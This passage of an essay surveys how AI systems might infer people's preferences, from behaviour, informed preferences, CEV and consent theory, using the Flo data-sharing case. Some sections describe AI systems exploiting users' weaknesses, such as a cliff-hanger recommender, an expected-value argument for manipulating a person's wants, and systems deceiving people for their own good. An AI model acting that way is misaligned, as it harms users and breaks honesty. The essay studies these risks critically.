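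Another option is to observe the same person in two environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this can reveal her rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. If she is uninformed, this helps only if she notices the difference. When Flo began sending data to Facebook, the consequences of using the app changed, but its users had no reason to behave differently.

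People also learn from experience, which suggests giving more weight to their later choices. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone still discovering what she likes, such as a film viewer trying out genres. They first assume only that the learner's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. But they prove that any method of estimating how much she likes each option will fail for some learner who meets this assumption. The observer can recover more if the learner's estimates of every option converge on the truth and she chooses by the same kind of formula as above. Both versions assume that she finds out how rewarding each choice was after making it, as a film viewer does, but Flo's users learned nothing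 about where their data went from using it.

Developers can try to learn assumptions from examples instead of writing them down. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on behaviour paired with known goals, so that nobody has to specify how people go wrong. The model scored close to the maximum on an existing test of inferring goals from flawed behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, it inferred goals about as well as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor. The method requires people to behave the same way during training and in use. To apply it to a practice that people don't know about, developers would need a sample of people whose attitudes they had already established, probably by telling them about it. They would then be assuming that everyone else resembles the sample.

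Schwarzer and colleagues review theoretical work that found that a wrong model of how people behave almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred preferences. But with a correct model of people's mistakes, their irrational behaviour can reveal more about their preferences than rational behaviour would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away whichever reward she prefers, so her move doesn't reveal her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better. False beliefs can also reveal preferences. A shopper who wrongly believes that a shirt came from a sweatshop, and pays $20 more for another, has shown that she minds sweatshops.

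A proposal discussed below *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online post about inferring human values from behaviour, assumed that people may be wrong about almost anything except how they want their lives to go. When this assumption came up, the person who made the proposal replied that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

### Inferring values from other values

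De Font-Reaulx observes that people care about far more things than their actions can show. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as staying healthy. A machine could make similar inferences if it represented why people value things as well as how much.

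His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes,

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome x is how much better x is than its absence, multiplied by how much o raises the probability of x. For example, suppose that Miriam would rate avoiding the flu at 100 points, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth 6 points to her, even if she dislikes needles so little that r(o) is zero. If she believed that she was immune already, it would be worth nothing.

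This reply is the most useful for practices that people have never heard of. Suppose a Flo user is hiding her pregnancy from her employer and would pay $2,000 to keep it secret. If data sharing raises the chance of discovery by one percentage point, its cost to her under the formula is $20. A learner could calculate this even though she has never heard of the sharing or done anything that shows how she feels about it.

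However, the calculation leaves out r(o). Some people would object to strangers having their health records even if no harm could follow, and a learner cannot deduce that from their feelings about harm. The calculation also depends on knowing what the user most basically cares about. If the learner infers this from her behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies here too. De Font-Reaulx argues from examples and from research on how brains compute value, and does not test a learner. His examples are also easy, since hardly anyone wants a scorpion in the bedroom. People differ much more over how much privacy they would trade for a free app.

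The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. The user believes the sharing does not happen, so using the app costs her nothing if the formula uses her beliefs, but $20 if it uses the facts. A learner needs her beliefs to predict what she will do, but a system built to serve her has to choose between the two figures. De Font-Reaulx raises the same difficulty with a man who smokes only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health. He asks whether an AI system should help him smoke, and leaves the question open.

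### Exploiting people's mistakes

A system that knows how people go wrong can also take advantage of it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video had five features that matched users' preferences more or less well, such as its genre and story. Another five, such as cliff-hangers, worked on their weaknesses. Users were more likely to finish a video that suited them on either count, but only the first five features affected how much they got out of it. Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users:

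| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and weaknesses, and picks the video the user is most likely to finish | 77% | −2.4 |
| Picks the video the user would most prefer | 46% | +3 |

A value of zero means the user did as well as she would have by spending her time on something else. The exact values depend on the scale Gorman and Armstrong chose, and a more generous scale would have made the first recommender look harmless. But any system that maximises completed views will sacrifice some of the user's enjoyment whenever a cliff-hanger does more to keep her watching. A recommender that started with information only about users' preferences served them better at first, then worse as it learned their weaknesses.

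Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for AI systems to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and deduce values from behaviour. This is hard to do, because a system that learns from behaviour needs some account of people's mistakes. They suggest giving the system extra assumptions about human values, but acknowledge that writing a full list of these assumptions by hand would be impractical.

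Armstrong and Mindermann show that uncertainty about what people want can give a system a reason to manipulate them. Suppose that a system would earn 50 points by serving a person's present wants. It could instead manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide. The system assigns a 1% chance to the new want being genuine, in which case providing it would earn 100 points. Otherwise it would earn 49.6, because her original wants would be only slightly less satisfied. The expected score from manipulation is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.6, or about 50.1, so the system manipulates her even though it assigns a 99% chance to the new want not really being hers.

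Knowing what people don't know can be abused in a similar way. A successful belief model would divide an app's silent users into those who don't mind its data sharing and those who would object if they heard about it. A company could use this information to decide whom to tell, or to make sure the second group never found out.

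## Asking what people would want if informed

De Font-Reaulx left open whether an AI system should help a man smoke if he smokes only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. Many philosophers would answer that the system should go by the man's informed preference, which is what he would prefer if he had the relevant facts and reasoned well. By this standard, a Flo user's acceptance of data sharing counts as approval only if she would still have accepted it after learning about it.

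### Four versions of the standard

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) ranks pleasures by the preferences of people who have experienced them. Mill held that if almost everyone who knows two pleasures well prefers one, that one is more valuable, and that a person who has tried only one is in no position to judge.

The economist John Harsanyi applied the idea to each person separately. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour, which may come from false beliefs or careless thinking, from their "true" preferences. True preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi wanted social policy to follow true preferences, except for antisocial ones such as envy and malice.

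Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), imagined a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly while nobody praises, blames or persuades her. He considered her desires rational if they survived this process. A fear of all dogs that began with one bite in childhood would probably fade, so it would not count as rational.

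Peter Railton noticed that a well-informed person may want things that would do her ignorant self no good. A chess grandmaster has no use for beginners' lessons, but she would want her beginner self to have them. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want (clear fluids), rather than what the informed Lonnie would want to drink himself.

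These versions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose Mina tracks her pregnancy with a free app and does not know that it sends her entries to advertisers. A private app costs $5 a month, and 80% of people who have knowingly used both prefer the free one. If Mina learned about the sharing and thought it over, she would mind, mostly because her brother once read her diary aloud. The feeling would fade if she spent weeks thinking about what advertisers do with the data. But she is likely to read about the sharing in a newspaper first, and that would upset her badly.

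| Version | App it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mill's experienced judges | Free | Most people who know both apps prefer it |
| Harsanyi's true preferences | Private | Mina would mind if she knew and thought carefully |
| Brandt's surviving desires | Free | Her objection would fade after repeated exposure to the facts |
| Railton's advisor | Private | A fully informed Mina would not mind, but would want to spare her present self the shock |

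Harsanyi and Railton agree here only because of the newspaper. If the sharing would never become known, Railton's advisor would see no reason to spend the $5, but the private app would still be preferred on Harsanyi's version.

Mill meant his test for comparing kinds of pleasure, not for choosing apps. It is still practical, because a company could carry it out by asking real people, without predicting anything about Mina, but she may belong to the 20%. Harsanyi's version is the closest to endorsement. Brandt's could erase an objection that Mina would be sorry to lose.

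### Informed preferences as a target for AI

Gabriel lists six things that designers could align an AI system with:

1. Instructions: the system does what a person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what she means it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers.
4. Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed.
5. Interests: it does what is objectively best for her.
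6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

The list starts with instructions, the most literal target. King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got what he instructed but not what he intended. Yet even a clear intention or a revealed preference can come from a mistake. Gabriel thinks informed preferences would avoid many of these errors and come closer to what people really want.

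He has two reservations. First, designers would have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, so the system would no longer simply learn from the evidence. Second, as David Hume argued, a person can be fully informed and reason perfectly well about how to reach any goal, so learning more about his victim would not by itself make a stalker stop wanting her address.

Harsanyi's exclusion of malice would rule out the stalker's preferences, but it is a moral rule that cannot be derived from facts alone. Some philosophers hold a more demanding view of rationality, under which it would be irrational to devote one's life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel considers this view too contested to rely on. Aligning a system with people's interests would prevent it from helping them harm themselves, but it might still help them steal, since stealing may be in a person's interest.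 Gabriel prefers principles that people choose by a fair process. These could, for example, let a person direct the system as she likes as long as she does not harm others.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious version of the standard comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had developed further together.

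Yudkowsky begins with an easy case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B. Only one of Fred's beliefs has to change, and he would understand the reason at once. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to a person why her extrapolated self wanted something. He also worries about "spread", which is uncertainty about what she would want, and "muddle", which is contradiction among her wishes. The distance is small for a Flo user, because she would understand an explanation of one sentence about Facebook, but much larger for a wish she would form only after centuries of moral progress.

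The word "coherent" means that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky also thought that it should take less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. Where informed people still disagree, someone has to choose a rule for combining their wishes, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

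| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

If an option earns two points for each first place and one for each second place, C wins with 25 points. If the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes pass to the voters' next choices, A wins by 12 to 11. B wins under a third rule, which compares the options in pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and this rule breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, A over B. If these were already the voters' informed rankings, better information would not settle which option should win.

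In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that Yudkowsky's proposal still defines the right action by what people would want. If the AI concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some well-meant lies, it would tell those lies. They add that nobody today can check the output of the extrapolation against anything. This is a serious problem for a system that acts on behalf of everyone. In the diamond case, Fred can check the extrapolation by opening the box.

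### Whether one person can know enough

Mill assumed that some people know both sides of a comparison. David Sobel questions this in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare whole lives, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences cannot coexist in one mind. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish, for example, may be not knowing what other lives are like. Someone who has lived those other lives cannot have that experience.

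One possible solution is to imagine that she lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this works, because the person remembering the sheltered life would know things she did not know while living it.

Connie Rosati adds, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that appreciating a life requires a certain character as well as information. A cautious person may be unable to grasp what a mountaineer gets from danger, however many facts she learns. If she became someone who could appreciate every kind of life, she would be very different from who she is now, and it is unclear why that changed person's judgment should settle what is good for her as she is.

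Railton's advisor seems to help because the advisor knows the actual person's character and makes allowances for it. But Sobel fears that the advisor might see that person's ordinary life as we might see life after severe brain damage, and care little whether it continues. Railton could require the advisor to be sympathetic, which would make the advice kinder but add a value that the original standard was supposed to do without.

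These objections are strongest for choices between whole ways of living. They are weaker against the claim that a Flo user would mind data sharing, because she doesn't need to have lived a different life to know what she thinks of it.

### Order and vividness

A more general problem is that the same facts can lead a person to different conclusions, depending on the order in which she learns them. Suppose Mina scores the free app from −10 to +10, starting at zero, and each new fact moves her halfway from her present score to the score she would give based on that fact alone. She would give −10 for the fact that the sharing could reveal her pregnancy to her employer, and +10 for the fact that the app is good at spotting signs of complications. She ends at +2.5 if she learns about the sharing first, and at −2.5 if she learns about it second.

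Whether she keeps the app depends on the order in which she learns the same two facts. If she hears the bad news first, she goes to −5 and then up to +2.5, and keeps the app. If she hears the good news first, she goes to +5 and then down to −2.5, and leaves.

A perfectly rational person would give each fact the same weight in either order, so defenders can ask what Mina would want if she reasoned that way. But then they need to know how much weight each fact deserves in her view, which is what they were using the standard to find out. They could instead count only the preferences she would reach whatever the order of the facts. This is safer but would leave many questions unanswered, including whether Mina should keep the app.

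How vividly a fact is presented can also affect what an informed person wants. David Velleman argued against Brandt in 1988 that a fact can be represented in many ways, and that different representations may arouse different desires. For example, a photograph of a leaked medical record and a table of leak rates can both be accurate but may arouse different desires. Even plain wording can have this effect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite psychological research showing that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

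### Information that changes the person

Informing people can reveal an attitude they already had, but it can also lead them to form a new one. Defenders of informed preferences usually talk as if it only does the first. A woman who has always hated strangers reading her messages learns that an app lets them, and now dislikes the app. But a person who has never thought about data sharing may have no attitude to reveal, and may form one only when somebody asks, so that the way the question is asked partly determines the attitude.

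In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one she rejected, and many people fail to notice and give reasons for the choice they never made. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people tricked about which face they preferred carried the false preference into later choices, and secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If false information about herself can give a person a new preference, a preference that appears after a briefing is not always one she had all along.

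Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call alignment with informed preferences "a partial solution" in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think it can handle people who discover what they like, correct a false belief or think harder about what they value. It does not resolve cases where someone's values change without her becoming better informed, as when she takes up a new way of life or adapts to an oppressive one. Neither her earlier nor her later self is then more rational, and the facts do not determine which of them an AI system should serve.

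*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes judging a system partly by reflective endorsement, meaning whether a person would still support the course of events in hindsight. A system could pass that test by gradually turning the person into someone who approves of it, so the paper also limits how far and how fast the system may shift her preferences, relative to how they would have changed under some baseline. The paper leaves the choice of baseline open, but the choice matters because what would have happened if the system had done nothing is a sensible baseline for an app that sells advertising and a poor one for a teacher.

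### Correcting only the mistake that matters

Many of these difficulties come from asking what a person would want if she were fully informed. A weaker rule corrects only the factual errors relevant to the choice she faces, and doesn't change her values or other beliefs. Under this rule, Fred gets the right box, and we don't have to work out what he would want after living a thousand lives.

The shopper marks a shirt down by w × p, where w is how much she dislikes sweatshops and p is her estimate of the risk that the shirt came from one. If it did, the weaker rule sets p to 1 and leaves w unchanged. Brandt's process might also change w, by making her think about working conditions every day for a month.

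This is probably the most defensible version for judging acceptance, because it concerns the person as she is. But it does not supply w. If she never suspected a sweatshop, an observer cannot infer w from her purchases and has to guess. Someone must also decide which errors to correct. Suppose the free app is worth $5 a month to Mina. If she learned only that it shares her data, she would put the cost of the sharing at $8 and leave. If she also learned that the advertisers delete the data after a day, she would put the cost at $3 and stay. A company can therefore get the prediction it prefers by choosing which of her beliefs to correct.

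Kanwal and Tran turn a rule of this kind into a constraint on AI systems, which they call Epistemic Integrity. For every belief b that influences a person's preferences, they require that

expected error in b after the next interaction ≤ error in b now.

The Brier score is one way to measure a person's error against the evidence. It is the squared gap between the probability she gives a claim and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that her app shares data, and it does. Her error is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. If a false privacy policy lowers her estimate to 5%, her error rises to about 0.90, and the app has broken the rule against increasing a user's error.

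But an app that said nothing about sharing would leave her error at 0.49 and still satisfy the constraint, which bans making people's mistakes worse. Kanwal and Tran say only that a system "may also help reduce them" where there is reliable evidence. The constraint therefore allows a system to stay silent about a practice that people would object to.

The requirement that no relevant belief become less accurate could discourage honesty. If the app tells a user about the sharing, she may start to overestimate the chance that her employer will see her data. She would be better informed overall, but the rule as written forbids any expected increase in a relevant error. Weighting the errors by how much they affect her choice would be better, although someone would have to set the weights.

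Kanwal and Tran limit the constraint to factual error and exclude moral disagreement. This is sensible, since a system could otherwise treat a user's objection to surveillance as a mistake to correct. They also want designers to apply the constraint cautiously where the evidence is poor. As an example of beliefs shaping preferences, they cite their earlier finding that students changed their minds about what kind of education they wanted when the researchers corrected false theories about learning.

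The people who train AI models also have beliefs about what the models can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a study in which priming people about an AI agent's abilities changed both their beliefs about those abilities and their preferences between the agent's actions. A developer who collects those preferences without asking about the beliefs may train the agent to behave worse than it could.

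### Estimating informed preferences

Economists have studied whether a researcher who starts out knowing nothing about people's tastes can learn what those people would want if informed. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) uses the example of a company that wants to predict demand for an AI product its customers have not tried.

A standard method is to ask each participant for the highest price she would pay for a product. The researcher then draws a price at random, and she buys the product at that price if it is no higher than the one she named. Naming her true value is her best strategy, but the method gives her little reason to find out what the product is worth to her. Camara and colleagues add a first step, in which each participant predicts the average price that the whole group will name and earns a large bonus for accuracy.

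The researcher pays participants to learn about others, even though the goal is for them to learn about themselves. The method works because participants keep gathering information until their remaining errors are unrelated to one another, and in a large group unrelated errors cancel out. In favourable cases, the average is the same as if everyone had known their own value, and in unfavourable ones the estimate is no worse than one based on participants' initial beliefs.

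Camara and colleagues also prove that no method can give the same guarantee for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price. An example shows why the average is easier to estimate. Suppose a product is worth $10 to each of 100 people, but half say $5 and half say $15. The average answer is right, but we would predict from the answers that 50 people would buy at $12, when none would.

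This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether most users would reject a practice, because the answer also depends on how many people fall on one side of a line. The results also assume that the researcher has unlimited money and each participant can learn her own value at some finite cost. The second assumption fails for a Flo user if the company was hiding a practice from everyone, because no bonus would help her discover it.

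### Accuracy without preferences

Kazeev and Phan argue that preferences, informed or not, are the wrong way to achieve factual accuracy. People say they want accurate AI, but when they rate answers, they tend to reward those that feel right given their existing beliefs, which are often wrong. In surveys in rich countries, for example, the typical respondent underestimates the share of the world's children who have been vaccinated and overestimates extreme poverty.

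One solution would be to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false. Kazeev and Phan call this eliciting counterfactual preferences, and cite Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on the wider idea of inferring what people would want if they knew more. A developer could ask a patient which of two answers about a herbal remedy she would prefer if the remedy did not work. Kazeev and Phan accept that this would be better than just collecting ratings. But the patient's existing beliefs may distort her answer, and the model's accuracy would still depend on her preferences. Kazeev and Phan would rather score a model's factual claims against reality, using tests of forecasting and of whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

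Kazeev and Phan are right about facts. Whether a remedy works doesn't depend on what anyone would want to hear, and we can check it without imagining an idealised patient. But no test of accuracy can determine whether Mina would rather have her privacy or her $5. Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs to the people concerned, and they recommend that AI systems learn what people would prefer "given accurate information about consequences". So they still need informed preferences, but only for questions that the facts don't settle.

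Kazeev and Phan also warn that a system scored on good outcomes could learn to deceive people for their own good. A patient who is overconfident about a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it, and an exaggerated forecast may keep a runner training for months. They therefore make honesty a limit on the system's actions that no benefit can outweigh. Informed preferences alone would not rule out such lies, because a fully informed patient might agree that she had been better off not knowing.

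### Corrections that throw feedback away

Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can ignore what people actually want, or bully them, in the name of those selves. A developer who adjusts people's feedback to account for what they don't know has a milder form of this power.

Suppose a company collects 1,000 ratings of its app, and 600 are favourable. Of those 600, 500 come from people who have never heard of its data sharing. Of the 400 unfavourable ratings, 150 come from people who overestimate how much it shares.

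| Ratings the company removes | Favourable share of the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Complaints from misinformed users | 71% |
| Complaints from misinformed users and praise from uninformed ones | 29% |

The company could defend each removal in the second row, since every complaint it removed contained a mistake. Its error was looking for mistakes only among the people who disagreed with it. Even the 29% does not estimate what all users would think if informed, since the people who already know about the sharing may differ from the rest.

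Ghafouri and colleagues show that such decisions matter in practice, although they filtered out inconsistent raters rather than uninformed ones. They argue that some ratings express no real opinion, as when a person gives wildly different scores to routine greetings. In existing data on how people rate AI outputs, they found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise would mostly have cancelled out, so the removed raters must have leaned in a particular direction. It is hard to tell from the scores whether those raters were careless or were responding to something the others missed.

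For unstable ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues would have developers exclude or give less weight to those with no opinion behind them, interpret opinions formed on the spot with caution, and repair questions that different people understand differently. But consistent ratings aren't evidence that people know what they are rating. A Flo user in 2018 could have given the app five stars every week for a year and passed every test of stability.

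A developer can make it harder to abuse corrections to users' ratings by choosing the rule for them before seeing which way it moves the result, applying it equally to praise and complaints, and publishing the figures with and without it. These safeguards don't replace the judgement of the people whose ratings are corrected, and a company that believes a user would change her mind on learning a fact can usually tell her the fact.

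### Reflection and disclosure in Claude's constitution

The AI company Anthropic included a version of the informed-preference standard in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether users would endorse their reliance on it on reflection. A person who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and then Claude can write it for her. If she is trying to learn, she might not, on reflection, want Claude to do all the work. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but Anthropic also wants it to help the person find support elsewhere.

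This is closer to the weaker rule than to Yudkowsky's proposal, since Claude has to think about only one person and one habit. Claude still has to guess, because a user who says nothing about wanting to learn may be content or may not have noticed that her skills are fading.

Anthropic also gives Claude a test for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Claude can apply this test without working out what an idealised user would want. Flo would have failed it, because it told users the opposite of what it was doing. The test is weaker when the influence seems harmless to whoever exerts it. An assistant that regards flattery as good manners might be comfortable admitting that it flatters users. An assistant may also be willing to disclose an influence but never do so, and the user may then go on accepting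 it without knowing about it.

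## Tacit and hypothetical consent

Consent is a permission that changes what other people may do, while an informed preference is a fact about what would suit a person. A surgeon who knows that a patient would want an operation still has no right to operate until the patient agrees. Once the patient agrees, the surgeon may operate even if the patient dreads the operation.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consenting as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act, and taking on a duty not to interfere when the other person uses that right. Simmons warns that people also use "consent" for an attitude of approval, which gives nobody any rights. For example, whether a tenant has consented to the terms of a lease depends on whether she signed it, not on whether she likes the flat.

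Acceptance could therefore matter even when it is no evidence of what people want. If using an app counts as permission to share data, the company may share a user's data whether or not she wants it to.

### Living in a country

Philosophers first developed this argument about governments. John Locke held in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that only consent can place a free person under a government's authority, but few people have told their government that they consent. In a passage that Simmons quotes, Locke answers that anyone with "any possession, or enjoyment" of a country's territory has consented tacitly. For Locke, owning land counts as consent, and so does lodging in a house, travelling on the highway or simply being in the territory. A company uses the same argument when it writes that anyone who uses its website agrees to its terms.

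Hume gave two replies in *Of the Original Contract*. First, people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and most people think they owe allegiance to their government by birth, so it would be absurd to infer consent from their staying. Second, many people have no real alternative to staying, such as a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who would have to jump into the ocean and drown to escape the captain's authority. For Hume, the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its government and laws.

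Unlike the man on the ship, who knows where he is but cannot leave, a Flo user before February 2019 could leave whenever she liked but did not know what she was supposed to be agreeing to.

### When silence counts as a yes

Simmons accepts that people sometimes consent by saying nothing. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that next week's meeting, which everyone must attend, will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday. He asks for objections and nobody speaks. The members have now given him the right to move the meeting, and they have to be there on Tuesday. Simmons lists what has to be true for silence to have this effect:

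1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a reasonable period for objecting, and she knows how to object.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not cost her dearly.

A member's silence does not count as consent if objecting is too hard or its consequences are too severe. Objecting would be too hard if members could do it only by performing a perfect back handspring, and the consequences would be too severe if the chairman were also the local magistrate and jailed anyone who objected. Silence still counts as consent if a member is merely nervous, or worries that the chairman won't give him a lift to the station.

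Continued use of Flo fails at the first condition, since its users did not know there was anything to object to.

Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that only "imply" it. Some acts suggest that a person would have consented if someone had asked. Others, such as lecturing her friends that only an idiot would refuse to be governed, would be foolish unless she was ready to consent. Some bind her as if she had consented, but for a different reason. For example, a player who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to, because he is taking advantage of an arrangement that depends on them.

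Locke's traveller on the highway resembles the baseball player. Simmons argues that if the traveller owes the government obedience, he owes it out of fairness or gratitude. A company could similarly argue that users of a free app owe it something in return. But it would then have to show that what it took in return was fair, which is difficult if the users did not know it was taking anything.

Tacit consent still has defenders. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence. This may suit politics, where people usually know whom they could protest against, but people never actively dissent from a practice they have not heard of. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, interprets tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can overturn. This definition works better when people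 don't know about a practice. For example, a court could initially presume that Flo's users had agreed to how the app worked, then drop that presumption after reading the privacy policy.

### People who should have known

Puryear's *Consent by Residence* (2019) defends Locke's conclusion. Critics say that a person consents only if she acts voluntarily, knows that she is consenting and intends to consent. Puryear argues that these requirements are either too strict or easier to meet than the critics think.

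Puryear rejects the requirement that a person must intend to consent, using an example from a trip to Barbados. A sign outside the port terminal announced that entering counted as consent to a search. He read it and walked in because he wanted to get to the town. He did not intend to consent, but he could not have complained if the guards had searched him. He also thinks a person does not always have to intend the conduct that counts as consent. Suppose a host announces that anyone who stays past ten agrees to help pay for the cleaning. A guest hears this, gets absorbed in a conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the guest has to pay.

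Puryear argues that people can consent without knowing it, provided we could reasonably expect them to know. He borrows an example from Simmons, in which a man orders a meal without realising that restaurants charge for food. Simmons grants that the man has to pay if his ignorance is inexcusable. Puryear then argues that most educated adults understand that they submit to a foreign government's authority when they enter its country. He thinks they can easily see from this that they also consent to their own government's authority by staying at home, so they have no excuse for not knowing.

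This step is larger than Puryear suggests. A tourist may know that the local police will arrest her if she breaks the law, yet not think that she has agreed to anything. Similarly, Hume's subjects obeyed because they thought they were born to obey.

Puryear also responds to the example of the man on the ship, arguing that people stay voluntarily if they want to stay, even if they could not leave. Locke described a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to talk to, and is glad to be there. Puryear guesses that fewer than one in ten Americans would rather leave the country but cannot. However, whether someone wants to stay can depend on what she believes. The man in the locked room might want to leave if he knew somebody was recording the conversation.

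Edward's *Unintentional Consent* bears on the case of a person who could have read the terms but did not. Edward changes Simmons's example so that one board member is daydreaming when the chairman asks for objections. The others may well tell him later that he consented and has to come on Tuesday. Edward suggests that consent requires a person to be responsible for giving the sign of consent, not to intend it. The board member is responsible because he could have paid attention.

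Consider a driver who buys a car and never reads its terms, under which the manufacturer may sell data on how she drives:

| How the manufacturer presented the matter | Should she have known? |
|---|---|
| It had her sign a single sheet that said so in large print | Yes |
| It mentioned the sale on page 38 of a policy that takes 40 minutes to read | Unclear |
| It wrote in the policy summary that the data never leaves the car | No |

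The buried clause is the hard case, because skipping a policy that long is usually rational ignorance, and it seems odd to call such ignorance inexcusable. Puryear could reply that a diner who sensibly ignores the prices still owes for the meal. But everyone knows that restaurants charge, whereas a driver may have no reason to expect her car to report on her. The Barbados sign is a better model for unusual terms, and Puryear says that without the sign he would have had a valid complaint.

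Even if she should have known, the rule only settles who bears the consequences of her ignorance. The daydreaming board member may have to turn up on Tuesday, but the chairman has not learned whether Tuesday suits him. Likewise, a manufacturer with a valid signature may be entitled to sell the data without having any evidence that the driver approves. A value-learning system that counted such signatures as approval would wrongly treat permission as evidence of preference.

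### Agreements that nobody made

Hypothetical consent is permission that a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, warns against confusing it with tacit consent, which is a kind of actual consent. The standard example of hypothetical consent is an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. She has not agreed to it, even silently, but she would if she were awake, and most people think the doctor may go ahead.

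The best-known use of the idea is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people in an "original position", choosing the basic principles of their society while temporarily ignorant of their own tastes, talents, ambitions and convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that earlier philosophers had pictured the moral point of view as the judgement of one impartial person, whereas Rawls pictured it as a general agreement among free and equal people. He argues that people in this position would choose the greatest political liberty compatible with the same liberty for all, and would allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off. Rawls removes knowledge so that nobody can bargain for principles that favour people with her own talents, whereas informed-preference theories add it so that people can see what they want.

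Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weak kind of contract. Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One suggests throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to a rule of throwing in the hand if someone had raised the possibility before the game. But this shows only that the rule is fair and sensible, and his hypothetical agreement gives him no further reason to follow it.

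In Dworkin's next example, he does not know on Monday what his painting is worth, and would sell it for $100 if anyone asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. For the same reason, if a user learned about the sharing and objected, Flo could not defend it by saying that she would have clicked "agree" in 2017.

Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent can matter for the unconscious patient. If the patient later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions and condemns the doctor for giving him one, the doctor can answer that the patient would have agreed at the time. The patient lost nothing from the doctor's inability to consult him. In the painting case, by contrast, the buyer wants to enforce an agreement that the owner would have made on Monday but never did, even though the owner's situation has since changed.

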